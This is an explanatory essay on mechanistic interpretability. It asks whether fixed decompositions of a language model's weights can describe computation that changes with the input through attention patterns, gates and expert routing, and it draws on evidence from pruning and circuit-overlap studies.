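# Can a fixed decomposition of a network's weights describe computation that changes with the input?

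## What the objection says about fixed groups of weights

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out which algorithm a trained neural network runs by studying its internals. Some of its methods split the network's weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay the same afterward, into groups and treat each group as a mechanism, a part with its own job. This split is a fixed decomposition because the groups do not change with the input text. The objection is roughly that in a modern language model, which weights matter, and how much, depends on the text, so fixed groups may describe a computation that the model never performs in that form on any actual input. The objection has a weak version that is hard to dispute, a strong version that nobody seems to have defended in print, and a more awkward version in between.

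### What changes with the input and what does not

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies these lists by matrices of weights and passes the results through simple nonlinear functions. The intermediate lists, called activations, differ for every input. An input here means one token position together with the text before it.

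Attention layers move information between positions. Weight matrices turn the activations at each position into a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into proportions that add up to one (the attention pattern), and sums the values in those proportions. A head (one of several attention units that work side by side in a layer) can use the same matrices to copy from the previous word in one sentence and from a name ten words back in another.

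The other standard layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. In a plain MLP, one matrix maps the activations to thousands of neurons, a nonlinear function damps some of them, and a second matrix maps the result back to the original size. A gated MLP has an extra matrix that computes a gate for each neuron, a number that multiplies the neuron's value. When the gate is near zero, the neuron contributes almost nothing to the output. A mixture-of-experts layer holds many MLPs, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. Only the few experts with the best scores run, so the other experts' weights are not used for that token.

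Once the attention patterns, gates and routes for an input are set, the network reduces to one particular map from input to output, which one can write as a formula. This map, called the effective computation, varies with the input even though the weights are fixed.

### Directions in parameter space, and curvature

A network's weights can be treated as the coordinates of a single point in parameter space, which has one dimension for each weight. A direction in this space specifies a change to many weights at once, in fixed proportions. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed looking for mechanisms among the vectors of this space. In their example, a model might store the fact that the sky is blue in many neurons across several layers, but they contend that one vector would still implement it. On inputs where the model uses the fact, changing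 the weights along that vector would change the output. On all other inputs, deleting the vector from the weights would make no difference. Vectors that play this role and together sum to the network's full set of weights are called parameter components. Later methods build them from smaller pieces called subcomponents, each of which belongs to a single weight matrix, reads from one direction in the activations and writes to one direction.

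Curvature is another way to pick out directions. At the end of training, the slope of the loss (the model's average prediction error) is close to zero, so moving the weights a small distance ε along a direction v increases the loss by about ½ε²vᵀHv, where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The number vᵀHv is the curvature along v, and the larger it is, the more sensitive the loss is to that direction. Because the loss is an average over inputs, H is too. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) uses an approximation of this kind to split the weight matrices of language models into directions, sorted from most to least curved.

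Most interpretability work studies activations. Christensen and Riggs, in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), summarise its question as "what fired and what did it do?" They consider this work powerful but note that it has not produced an agreed way to factor the model itself. Braun and colleagues argue that the weights are the natural place to look because training writes the mechanisms into them. There is also a practical argument for studying the weights. Activation methods usually fit a simpler stand-in function to part of the network, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that this stand-in has a different form from the part it replaces. That makes it hard to know which weights to edit to get a given change in behaviour, or what the model will do on data unlike the data studied. Goodfire, the company where several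 of these researchers work, describes the parameters as "where the computations actually live". That is true, but a computation depends on the input as well as the weights, and the objection starts from this dependence.

### Three strengths of the objection

The weak form of the complaint, the selection objection, is that a list of fixed groups doesn't show which of them run on a given input. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into 9,972 live subcomponents, of which an average token position needed 205, about 2 percent, so the full list gives very little information about any one position. The selected subcomponents only approximate the original model. When only they are switched on, the loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training.

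Researchers who decompose weights make this point themselves. In an interview with Filan (2025), *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey, a co-author of both papers, said that neural networks are interesting because they can apply different transformations to different inputs, and that a decomposition should break up these transformations. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not equally, since otherwise it would have no separable parts to find.

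Filan and Sharkey tested the idea with the example of a car. The brakes are always on the car, but the driver uses them only some of the time. Removing them would not change a stretch of driving on an open road where nobody brakes. The parts stay fixed while their use varies, and much of the dispute about fixed decompositions comes from confusing the two. Filan then raised the problem that if a part counts as in use whenever a small change to it would change the behaviour, the brakes are always in use, because pressing the pedal slightly would slow the car at any moment. Sharkey answered that the small-change test is only a substitute for removal, which is the test that counts. This exchange matters for curvature because curvature is itself a small-change test.

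The middle version, the averaging objection, is that groups defined by an average over inputs are the wrong groups, and that selecting among them afterwards cannot fix this. In a made-up example, u and v are perpendicular directions of unit length. Half the inputs depend only on u and half only on v, with the same curvature c. The average curvature is (c/2)(uuᵀ + vvᵀ), which gives the same value, c/2, for every direction in the plane of u and v. The average therefore doesn't distinguish u and v from (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. Each of these last two directions mixes the two mechanisms, so removing either direction generally changes the output on every input.

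Sharkey also described this failure, using a hypothetical three-layer network made up of two separate networks, each handling half of the data. If the whole is split into six parts that follow the divide between the two networks, each input uses only three of them, but if the six parts cut across that divide, every input uses all six.

The closest published statement of the averaging objection is in a paper that itself uses curvature. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* notes that directions which are flat on average may be sharply curved for a few datapoints, and that uncommon directions with low measured curvature could hold precise and sophisticated structure. The paper presents this as a limit on its method and does not conclude that the groups are wrong. Its claim is that high curvature, across the whole population of inputs, goes with weights that many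 datapoints share. An average is a reasonable tool for that claim, though a worse one for a question about a single prompt. Christensen and Riggs describe Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which avoids the problem by using gradients computed separately for each sample. Their choice of method does not show that they would raise the objection against other methods.

The strong version, the no-parts objection, is that no fixed set of groups could be right, because the mechanism exists only once the input has set the gates. We have found no clear published advocate of it, though one may exist. The most closely related papers address a different question. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) studies networks in which each neuron's activation function is made of a few straight segments. Each input puts every neuron on one of its segments. Inputs that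 share the same configuration across all neurons form a convex region, called a polytope, within which the network is one linear map plus a constant. With k segments per neuron and N neurons, there are up to kᴺ configurations, so 50 two-segment neurons allow about 10¹⁵. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats polytopes as the basic units of a network and questions whether neurons or directions should be treated that way.

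One can argue for the no-parts objection on the grounds that the real units are regions of input space, each with its own map, so a single list of weight groups looks like the wrong kind of object. This conclusion doesn't safely follow. Even a quadrillion maps are related if they all come from the same few thousand weights, and we can't infer from the number of regions how few parts might generate them. The division into regions, each with its own map, also isn't exact for attention or for smooth activation functions, which have no straight segments.

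### The reply, and how far it reaches

The main reply is that fixed weight matrices compute the queries, keys, gates and router scores from the input. A fixed part can therefore include both the weights that compute an attention pattern and the weights that act on the result. The post that announced *attribution based parameter decomposition*, the first of these methods, suggests that the weights behind the query-key lookup for a stored fact could form one component, and that only a small subset of all the components may be active on any given input. On this view, a fixed set of parts and a selection that varies with the input might be enough to describe the computation.

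A part can be present but idle if the direction it reads from is missing from the activations, so that it writes nothing, or if the neuron it feeds stays at zero. The introduction *making sense of parameter space decomposition* adds a case from attention, where a piece of the query matrix may match nothing in the keys and can then be removed without effect.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) also provides some direct evidence for the reply. It revisits a known circuit that a language model uses to work out which of two named people a sentence should mention next. One attention head in the circuit helps keep the model from repeating the wrong name. Deleting one query component and one key component from the frozen weights substantially suppressed that head's attention at the relevant position. So in this case, an attention pattern computed separately for each input depends on two components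 that stay the same across inputs. This is only one pattern in one well-studied task, and according to the paper, its decomposition does not isolate every mechanism at the finest possible grain.

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* goes much further and claims that the method of Bushnaq and colleagues applies to any neural network architecture. This may be true, but the model they decomposed has ordinary attention and plain MLPs, with no gated layers or experts, so the claim is still untested for two of the three kinds of layer that motivate the objection.

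The reply answers the selection objection only if the method supplies a selection, which a curvature split alone does not do. Even then, some selections are inadequate. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that satisfies the reply but explains nothing. For each training input, it has a component that gives the right output on that input and is selected only there. One more component, which is never selected, makes the sum equal the original weights. The components are fixed, the selection varies with the input, and the outputs match perfectly, but the decomposition is just a lookup table. To exclude it, they require that the output stay the same whichever unselected components are kept or removed.

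The averaging objection still holds almost entirely. Some fixed set of parts may suffice, but that doesn't justify the particular set that an averaged curvature matrix produces. Methods that select parts for each input also average, since each training step pools many inputs, but they select before averaging, so the u-and-v confusion doesn't arise in the same way. They can still have a milder version of the problem. Filan asked whether a car's speedometer and steering wheel would be identified as one part, since both are in use whenever the car is moving, and Sharkey agreed that telling mechanisms apart requires inputs on which their use differs. *making sense of parameter space decomposition* lists the extreme case as an open question, which is whether a core of mechanisms that every input needs can be separated at all.

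The reply removes the simplest argument for the no-parts objection, that gates are something over and above the weights, but it does not settle how the parts combine. Although the components sum to the network's weights, their effects on the output do not add up, because nonlinear functions come in between. A comment under *attribution based parameter decomposition* argues that the additive form is probably no handicap, because information theory and the mathematics of superposition (the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions) both suggest that a network cannot hold more independent mechanisms than its parameter space has room for, so a plain sum should be able to represent them all. This argument would not show that each part in the sum means something without the others. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out very complicated interactions between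 subcomponents at the neurons. Their graphs record how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given prompt, but one cannot compute the model's output from such a graph alone.

They also remark in a footnote that one would first have to accept that mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models. Sharkey told Filan that he had not decided whether a network has one true decomposition or whether the best one is the shortest description that works. If it is the shortest description, one can test the no-parts objection. If the objection is right, any fixed list of parts good enough to reproduce the model will be very long, or will need most of its entries on every input.

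## Writing out the computation that runs on one input

To judge whether a fixed list of parts describes what a model does on a given input, we first need an exact description of that computation. A short formula gives this description for attention, gated MLPs and experts. Below, x denotes the activations entering a layer, and x_j denotes those at position j.

### Attention with the pattern held fixed

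Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, split the work of an attention head into two operations. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, set the attention pattern. The value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O (which maps the head's result back to the size of the activations) determine what the head copies. The head's output at position i is

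head(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij(x) · W_O W_V x_j

where A_ij(x) is the share of its attention that position i gives to position j. The product W_O W_V is fixed. The pattern A(x) depends on the input, because it is the softmax (the function that turns scores into proportions) of the scores xᵀW_QᵀW_K x.

The paper justifies treating the two operations separately with a thought experiment in which the model runs twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second uses the recorded patterns instead of computing them. On the second run, each head only multiplies by constants and adds, so in a model with attention layers but no MLPs, the scores for the next token are a linear function of the tokens. The paper studied toy models of this kind with at most two layers, and its analysis ignored normalisation.

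Suppose an attention head works on single numbers, has a value-output weight of 2, and reads the source values 1 and 5. With attention (0.9, 0.1), its output is 2 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5) = 2.8. With attention (0.1, 0.9), it is 2 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5) = 9.2. The output more than triples although the weight stays at 2. Describing this head as "doubles and copies" is correct for the fixed part, but it isn't enough to predict which of the two outputs the head will produce.

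Layers also combine. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so one can multiply out a stack of frozen attention layers into a sum of paths from the input tokens to the output. In a two-layer model, some paths run through a head in each layer, and each of these behaves like an extra "virtual" head whose pattern is the product of the two patterns. (Elhage and colleagues found that these virtual heads mattered little in their small models.)

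### Attention as a hypernetwork

When a layer has several attention heads, position i receives x_j multiplied by a single matrix, the sum over heads h of A^h_ij(x) W_O^h W_V^h. In *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) interpret this sum as a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. The attention scores for a pair of positions, one per head, form a short code that specifies which matrix the layer uses for that pair.

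The matrix between two positions can differ for every pair and every input, but with twelve heads it is always a weighted sum of the same twelve matrices. Only the twelve coefficients vary, which supports the view that fixed parts can describe the computation.

Schug and colleagues then tested whether trained models use the code. They trained small transformers to infer logical functions from examples in the prompt, where each function joined several terms, and held some combinations of terms out of training. A simple classifier could predict from the code which terms a held-out function contained, but this correlation doesn't show that the code causes the behaviour. They next tested the supposed mechanism more directly by changing attention to strengthen it. They added a nonlinear step between the value and output matrices and normalised the scores across heads. As they held out more combinations,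 this version lost less accuracy than ordinary attention did, though no version could handle functions built from terms absent from training.

The gain is only moderate evidence that ordinary attention works this way. Schug and colleagues also introduced a symbolic reasoning test, and *In-Context Compositional Learning via Sparse Coding Transformer* (2025) reports higher accuracy on it than their modified version, using a different change that makes the attention maps sparse. Results from small models trained on synthetic puzzles are also weak evidence of how a large language model uses its heads.

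### Gated layers and experts

The most common gated MLP in current language models is SwiGLU, one of several variants in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). According to *Prox* (2026), Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral all use it. Its formula is

MLP(x) = W_down · diag(Swish(W_gate x)) · W_up x

Here W_up x holds the neurons' values, and W_down maps back to the original size. The function Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns each entry of W_gate x into a gate, and diag(…) is the diagonal matrix of these gates. Only this diagonal matrix depends on x, and once its entries are fixed, the layer multiplies x by a single matrix.

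If a neuron's gate has a pre-activation (the number that goes into Swish) of −4, the neuron's value is multiplied by about −0.07. If the pre-activation is +4, the multiplier is about 3.93. A neuron with the value 3 therefore passes on −0.22 in the first case and 11.8 in the second, through the same column of W_down. The gate can amplify the value or flip its sign, which a switch between 0 and 1 couldn't do.

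In a mixture-of-experts layer, call the bracket-free matrix above M_e(x) for expert e, let T(x) be the set of experts that the router chooses, and let r_e(x) be the weight it gives to each. The layer computes

MoE(x) = Σ_{e in T(x)} r_e(x) · M_e(x) x

If the router picks two of eight experts, with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and their outputs along some direction are 10 and −2, the layer's output along that direction is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−2) = 6.4. This input adds nothing to the measured curvature of the other six experts' weights, so the measurement for a rarely chosen expert depends on few inputs.

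| Layer | Same for every input | Set by the input |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O of each head | one pattern per head |
| Gated MLP | W_gate, W_up, W_down | one gate value per neuron |
| Mixture of experts | the router's weights and every expert's matrices | which experts run, their router weights, and the gates inside them |

For real models, the last column can have more entries. Normalisation divides the activations by a measure of their size, which is another number computed from the input. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) also mentions work that adds gates to attention itself.

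### The whole model as one linear map

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze the attention patterns, gates and normalisation terms of complete language models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. For a given prompt, the frozen model reduces to one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's embedding (the list of numbers that initially represents it) by its matrix and adding the results reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. The ordinary Jacobian, the matrix of the output's derivatives with nothing frozen, did not reproduce it. The matrices are different for every prompt and no longer reproduce the output if the embeddings change even slightly.

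The algebra guarantees this close match, even for a network with random weights. Swish, for example, is z times another function of z, so freezing that other function at the chosen point always leaves a linear function with the right value there. Golden's more informative finding is that the matrices have very low rank, meaning that a few directions account for most of their effect. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", some of the leading directions correspond to tokens about bridges and local geography.

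A computation can also be divided into weights and input-dependent factors in more than one way. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* includes a version without Swish, in which each neuron's output is the product of two linear functions of x. Either function can be treated as the gate and frozen at its value for a given x. The two choices give different matrices but the same output for that x.

*Learning without training* (2025) takes this freedom further by describing the prompt as a change to the weights. Let a be what the attention layer passes to the MLP for some token when it has no context, and a + δ what it passes when it has. If W is the MLP's first matrix, then

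W(a + δ) = (W + Wδaᵀ/‖a‖²) a

because aᵀa/‖a‖² is 1. The context has the same effect on the MLP as adding a matrix of rank one to W. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result and checks it on multi-layer transformers trained to do linear regression from examples in the prompt. So one can say, correctly, that the weights in effect change with the context, and also that the weights stay put while the activations change. *Learning without training* notes that the identity holds for any prompt and any weights, even those of an untrained network. It therefore can't count as evidence that a trained model has no fixed parts.

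### What freezing leaves out

A frozen pattern doesn't explain why the head attended where it did. Elhage and colleagues describe two ways an earlier head can affect a later one. It can change what the later head copies, which the frozen formula handles by multiplying matrices. It can also change the later head's queries and keys, and so its pattern, which the frozen formula holds fixed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), a team at Anthropic, call the explanation of attention patterns "a major missing piece" in their earlier methods, which had concentrated on MLPs. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, likewise treat the cause of each head's attention as a crucial part of finding a circuit. One way to explain a head's attention is to split its scores into contributions from pairs of fixed components.

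Freezing also hides what would happen if the weights changed. Write a neuron's output as y = g·v, the gate times the value, and let θ be any weight that affects them. By the product rule,

dy/dθ = (dg/dθ)·v + g·(dv/dθ)

The first term is the route through the gate, and the second is the route through the value. If the gate is frozen, the first term is zero. The rule has the same form for attention, with the pattern in place of g and the copied values in place of v.

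Query and key weights affect their own layer's output only through the attention pattern, so freezing the pattern makes them look irrelevant. In the head that reads 1 and 5, let s be the score of the first source minus the score of the second. When the attention is (0.9, 0.1), a small increase in s lowers the output by about 0.72 times that increase, but the formula with frozen attention gives no change.

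A weight in an earlier layer usually affects a neuron through both its gate and its value, and then the derivative computed with the gate frozen can even have the wrong sign. Suppose an earlier weight θ feeds the same number to the gate and the value, so that y = Swish(θ)·θ. At θ = −4, the value route contributes −0.07 to the derivative and the gate route +0.21, for a total of about +0.14. With the gate frozen, a small increase in θ would appear to lower the output, when it actually raises it. At θ = +4, both contributions are positive, but the frozen calculation gives only 3.93 of the total 8.14.

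Gradients and curvature calculated on the unfrozen model include both routes, so it would be wrong to object that curvature methods based on them ignore gates. The averaging objection is a separate one, about pooling these quantities over inputs.

Hard switches are an exception. The common ReLU function passes a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0, so its gate is 1 or 0. Away from the switching point, the gate's derivative is 0 and the frozen gradient is the whole gradient. The choice of experts is also a hard switch, although the router weights of the chosen experts vary smoothly. A ReLU neuron's output approaches 0 from both sides of its switching point, so it doesn't jump. Replacing one expert with another generally does make the output jump, and that jump can't be predicted from a derivative taken before the switch.

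### Experiments that separate gates from weights

*Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) studied whether the gates or the weights hold what a ReLU network for images has learned. It divided the network into paths, each of which runs from one input number through one neuron per layer to the output. A path contributes its input number times the product of its gates times the product of its weights. The network's output is the sum of these contributions, which is the inner product of two long vectors, one built from the inputs and gates and the other from the weights alone. Even the paper's small network for handwritten digits, with four hidden layers of 128 neurons, has about 210 billion paths to each output, so the decomposition is useful for theory but has too many parts for anyone to read.

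The neural path kernel measures how similar the first vector is for two inputs. It multiplies the ordinary similarity of the inputs by the number of paths that are open for both. In very wide networks whose gates are fixed independently of the randomly initialised weights, this kernel provably governs how gradient descent learns the weights.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh then copied the gates of a trained network, froze them, and trained a second network's weights from scratch with those gates. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one such network reached 79.7 percent accuracy, against 80.3 percent for ordinary training and 67.1 percent with frozen random gates. Gates copied after 10 epochs (passes through the data) gave 72 percent and those copied after 60 gave about 79, so the gates kept improving during training. They conclude that almost all the information a ReLU network learns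 is in its gates.

That conclusion seems too strong. In another architecture with a different optimiser, frozen trained gates gave 63.1 percent, ordinary training 67.0 and random gates 58.9, so the trained gates recovered only about half of the difference. The weights alone must be able to learn much of the task, since random gates also do well. Fiat and colleagues had earlier tested the opposite hypothesis, that training the linear part accounts for most of the success of ReLU networks. The trained network's own weights also computed the copied gates, so the result is about which job of the weights matters most. When smooth gates were learned in a separate network, the gate route and the weight route contributed to learning on a similar scale, so the first term of the product rule should not be dropped.

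*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) completely separates the gates from the linear computation. In its gated deep linear networks, the researcher specifies the gates for each input as part of the data, and everything else is linear. Such a network can still compute nonlinear functions such as XOR (answer yes if exactly one of two inputs is on), which no purely linear network can do. It solves XOR with four pathways, each open for one example, and its learning curve closely follows that of a ReLU network.

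Their main theoretical result is that gates influence learning only through averages taken separately for each pathway or pair of pathways. For a pathway p with gate g_p, one such average is ⟨g_p y xᵀ⟩, the correlation between inputs x and targets y, where inputs that close the pathway contribute zero. Other averages compare the inputs of two pathways, and these are zero if the two are never open together. These are still averages over data, but they preserve the distinction that the pooled curvature lost in the example with u and v. The drawback is that N pathways can require N² of these comparisons.

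Saxe and colleagues also give the clearest example of fixed weights carrying out many different computations. Their network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, and all 49 possible routes between them went through the same hidden matrix. They trained each input kind with only four output kinds, and the network then performed perfectly on the 21 routes it had never seen. The shared matrix is part of more pathways than the other matrices, so it learns faster, which favours a common representation over separate solutions for each route. For this network, a fixed hidden matrix plus a list of gates is a much better description than 49 separate maps. But the researchers supplied the gates, so it remains unclear whether one could find equally tidy parts in a language model, where the same training has to produce both the weights that transform the input and the weights that set the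 gates.

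## Measuring how far the weights in use change between inputs

How much the objection matters depends on how much the weights a trained model uses change between inputs. If a model used nearly the same weights on every input, a fixed list of parts would describe each run well, and averaging over inputs would lose little. Most of the measurements below come from dense models, which have no router and run all their weights on every token. The measurements usually treat attention heads and MLP neurons as the units, and engineers made many of them to speed models up by skipping whatever an input doesn't need.

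### Overlap, and the cost of a fixed set

For an input x, let S(x) be the smallest set of heads and neurons that keeps the output nearly the same when all the others are set to zero. There are too many subsets to search them all, so researchers rank heads and neurons by a score that is quick to compute, such as the size of their output, and keep the top ones.

The usual way to compare two such sets is the Jaccard index, the number of units in both divided by the number in either. Two sets of 100 neurons that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. Whether that is high depends on how large the sets are relative to the total number of units. If each set is a random fraction q of all units, the expected index is about q/(2 − q), which is 0.03 when q is 5 percent and 0.33 when q is half.

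A second measurement compares the input-specific sets with one fixed set of the same size. Let D(x, S) be the change in the output on x when only S runs. Then, for sets of any given size,

average over x of min_S D(x, S) ≤ min_S of the average over x of D(x, S)

because each input is free to choose the fixed set. With a perfect search, input-specific sets can't lose this comparison, so the informative quantity is the size of the gap. If an experiment on an unchanged model finds that the fixed set wins, the method of choosing sets has failed somewhere.

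### ReLU models, where most neurons are off

In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the term contextual sparsity for small, input-dependent sets of attention heads and neurons that give about the same output as the full model. They tested three OPT language models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, by running each example twice. On the first run they recorded which heads and neurons had large outputs, and on the second they used only those. Performance stayed similar with up to 80 percent of the heads and 95 percent of the neurons off, and different examples needed different sets.

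The result for neurons is less impressive than it looks, because OPT uses ReLU, and removing a neuron that already outputs zero changes nothing. Dong, Chen and Chi (2024) report in *Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation* that fewer than 5 percent of the neurons in OPT-175B have nonzero values on a given token. On BLOOM, which uses a different activation function, Liu and colleagues removed only 30 percent of the neurons. The result for heads is more surprising, because a head's attention weights always add up to one and so can't all be zero.

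They also tried choosing the sets of units from the current token's embedding alone, without the preceding text, and accuracy fell even with half the units off. Small predictors that used the activations at each layer let OPT-175B run at 75 percent sparsity (the share of units switched off) before accuracy dropped. So the choice of units depends on context as well as the current token. The sets chosen from the embedding still changed from token to token, though, so this comparison doesn't test a fixed set.

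Another measurement by Liu and colleagues needs a better baseline. They found that the number of units needed by at least one input in a batch grew more slowly than the batch, and took this as a sign that some units are far more popular than others. But random choices also produce slow growth. If 32 inputs each picked 5 percent of the neurons at random, they would use 1 − 0.95³², or about 81 percent, rather than the 160 percent that proportional growth would give. Only growth slower than this random baseline would be evidence of popular units.

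### Gated models, where exact zeros are rare

Almost every neuron in a gated MLP contributes something, so researchers have to choose a threshold below which they ignore a contribution. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) kept the fewest neurons whose absolute outputs add up to a chosen share of the total. With outputs of 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4 and a share of 80 percent, this rule keeps the first two. The critical sparsity, the highest at which a model kept at least 99 percent of its accuracy on nine standard tasks, was 50 percent for Gemma 3 1B, 74 percent for Gemma 3 27B and 52 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. By this measure, these models need between a quarter and half of their neurons for each token, far more than OPT does. The sparsity that a model could tolerate also varied between tasks, so a threshold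 tuned on one dataset may not suit another.

Zeroing the smallest gate values worked much less well than zeroing the smallest outputs. The smallest and largest Gemma models tolerated zeroing only 23 and 53 percent of them, respectively, presumably because a small gate can multiply a large value. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) notes that the product of gate and value contains information from both branches but is available only after both have been computed, so it can't save that work. This is a problem for engineers but not for someone studying a model, who can compute everything first and then rank neurons by the product.

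Critical sparsity measures how large the sets of neurons are, so it would be the same whether a model used the same quarter of its neurons on every token or a different quarter each time. Dong and colleagues measured change directly in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, which are both gated. They scored each neuron by its relative activation over a whole text, then used the Jaccard index to compare the top-scoring neurons between texts. In most layers the overlap was low unless the sets were large enough to overlap heavily by chance. Within one text, however, the same neurons tended to be strongly active from token to token. This was also true of shuffled text and random tokens, perhaps even more consistently. Random tokens have no common subject, so neurons that stay active throughout a text aren't necessarily the mechanism for processing its subject.

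### One fixed set against a set for each input

Dong and colleagues also compared fixed and per-prompt selections of the same size. They ran the full model on a news article, then used half of its neurons to generate the summary. They chose that half either once, from scores pooled over the whole dataset, or separately for each prompt. *IG-Pruning* (2025) makes a similar comparison with whole blocks of the network. It selects which blocks to skip for each input, whereas its baselines skip a fixed set chosen once, offline.

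| Model and units removed | Full model | Best fixed choice | Choice for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, half of the neurons (Dong and colleagues) | 27.15 | 23.28 | 24.75 |
| Gemma 7B, half of the neurons (Dong and colleagues) | 26.86 | 22.48 | 25.86 |
| Llama 3 8B, 25 percent sparsity (*IG-Pruning*) | 100 | 76.32 | 87.18 |
| Qwen 3 8B, 13.9 percent sparsity (*IG-Pruning*) | 100 | 90.37 | 96.01 |

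The first two rows give Rouge-1, a score for word overlap with a reference summary, and the last two give the percentage of the full model's performance. Choosing neurons for each prompt recovered about 38 percent of the performance that the fixed set lost in Llama and 77 percent in Gemma. Even so, the fixed sets kept much of the full model's performance.

The apparent benefit of adapting to each input depends on how good the fixed set is. When Dong and colleagues chose half of Gemma's neurons by the size of their weights, the score fell to 1.49, so a comparison with that baseline would have greatly exaggerated the benefit. Their pooled set had the advantage of serving only one task. A single set for all kinds of text would probably do worse.

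Kim, Lee and Do (2026), in *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference*, combined static and dynamic pruning in Llama 2 7B. Three static methods permanently deleted individual weights, and a dynamic method called TEAL skipped the weights that would multiply small activations for each token. At equal total sparsity, the model predicted text best with a moderate amount of each kind of pruning. This suggests that some weights can be removed for nearly all inputs and others only for some.

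Kim and colleagues then checked whether the two kinds of pruning removed the same weights. If each removes 60 percent independently, the overlap should be 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent of all weights. The measured overlaps were at or slightly below the level expected from independence. This is unsurprising for one of the static methods, which uses only the size of the weights. The other two use activation statistics from 128 sample texts, yet the weights they removed hardly predicted which ones TEAL would skip for a given token. That fits the averaging objection, although part of the mismatch may arise because the static methods remove single weights while TEAL skips whole columns of a matrix.

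In *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026), input-dependent pruning beat static pruning on an instruction-following model but mostly did worse on a reasoning model. This is weak evidence that reasoning models use the same weights on every input, because many of the input-dependent methods trained unstably on the reasoning model and ended with a higher loss. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) reports that choosing a set of neurons once and keeping it for a whole answer degrades reasoning models with long outputs, which suggests that the useful neurons change as the answer proceeds.

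Methods that train the masks and the model together can show that a model can learn to use its weights selectively, but not how selectively it used them before that training. For example, *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes models of 6 to 12 billion parameters so that 3 billion are active for a given prompt.

### The same task in different prompts

Interpretability researchers more often measure a unit's use by its effect on the answer than by the size of its activation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models on six tasks, with 1,000 prompts per task. They paired each prompt with an altered one that had a different answer. They then estimated how much the answer would change if each unit took its activation from the altered prompt, and kept the top 10 percent of units as that prompt's circuit.

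They then measured the share of each circuit made up of units that appeared in at least half of the circuits for the same task. The median was 88.6 percent when the units were heads and whole MLP blocks, and 3.9 percent when they were single neurons. The same models therefore look almost fixed or almost entirely variable depending on the choice of unit.

The high figure is partly due to the coarse units. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, and a circuit holds about 23 components. The shared circuits of the Gemma 2 models consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks, and any two sets of 23 chosen from the same 26 blocks share at least 20. An MLP block can also matter on every prompt while the neurons that matter within it change. The low figure is still compatible with some sharing. A few neurons appeared in the circuits for at least half of 1,000 prompts, whereas almost none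 would if the circuits were random, and removing those few usually hurt the task more than removing an equal number of other neurons.

Even a small change in wording can change which connections a network uses. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-2 small used almost entirely separate sets of connections for two sentence templates that tested the same grammatical rule, while prompts with the same template shared many connections. A circuit averaged over both templates would mix the two sets. Attention heads seem to vary less. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that 73 percent of the heads that represent a task, such as naming a country's capital, were the same whether the prompt gave examples or instructions.

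Some of the variation between circuits comes from which inputs were sampled. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits from repeated draws of the same kind of input with circuits from different kinds. For attention, the overlap (Jaccard index) was only 0.014 to 0.042 higher within a kind than between kinds, so most of the disagreement between two circuits would have appeared even if both came from the same kind of input. Low overlap between inputs should therefore be compared with the overlap between repeated draws.

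### What low overlap can hide

The measured overlap between two tasks can depend on the threshold for including a component. In *K-MSHC* (2025), the heads for grammar and for arithmetic overlapped by about 20 percent when the sets included weaker heads, and hardly at all when they included only the strongest. Reporting the overlap at several set sizes, with the chance value for each, avoids this problem. The method for ranking components can affect the overlap at least as much. Li and Subramani applied two methods to the same models and tasks, and the sets of heads and MLP blocks from the two methods had a Jaccard index of 0.23. Sets for different tasks under one method had a higher index, 0.56.

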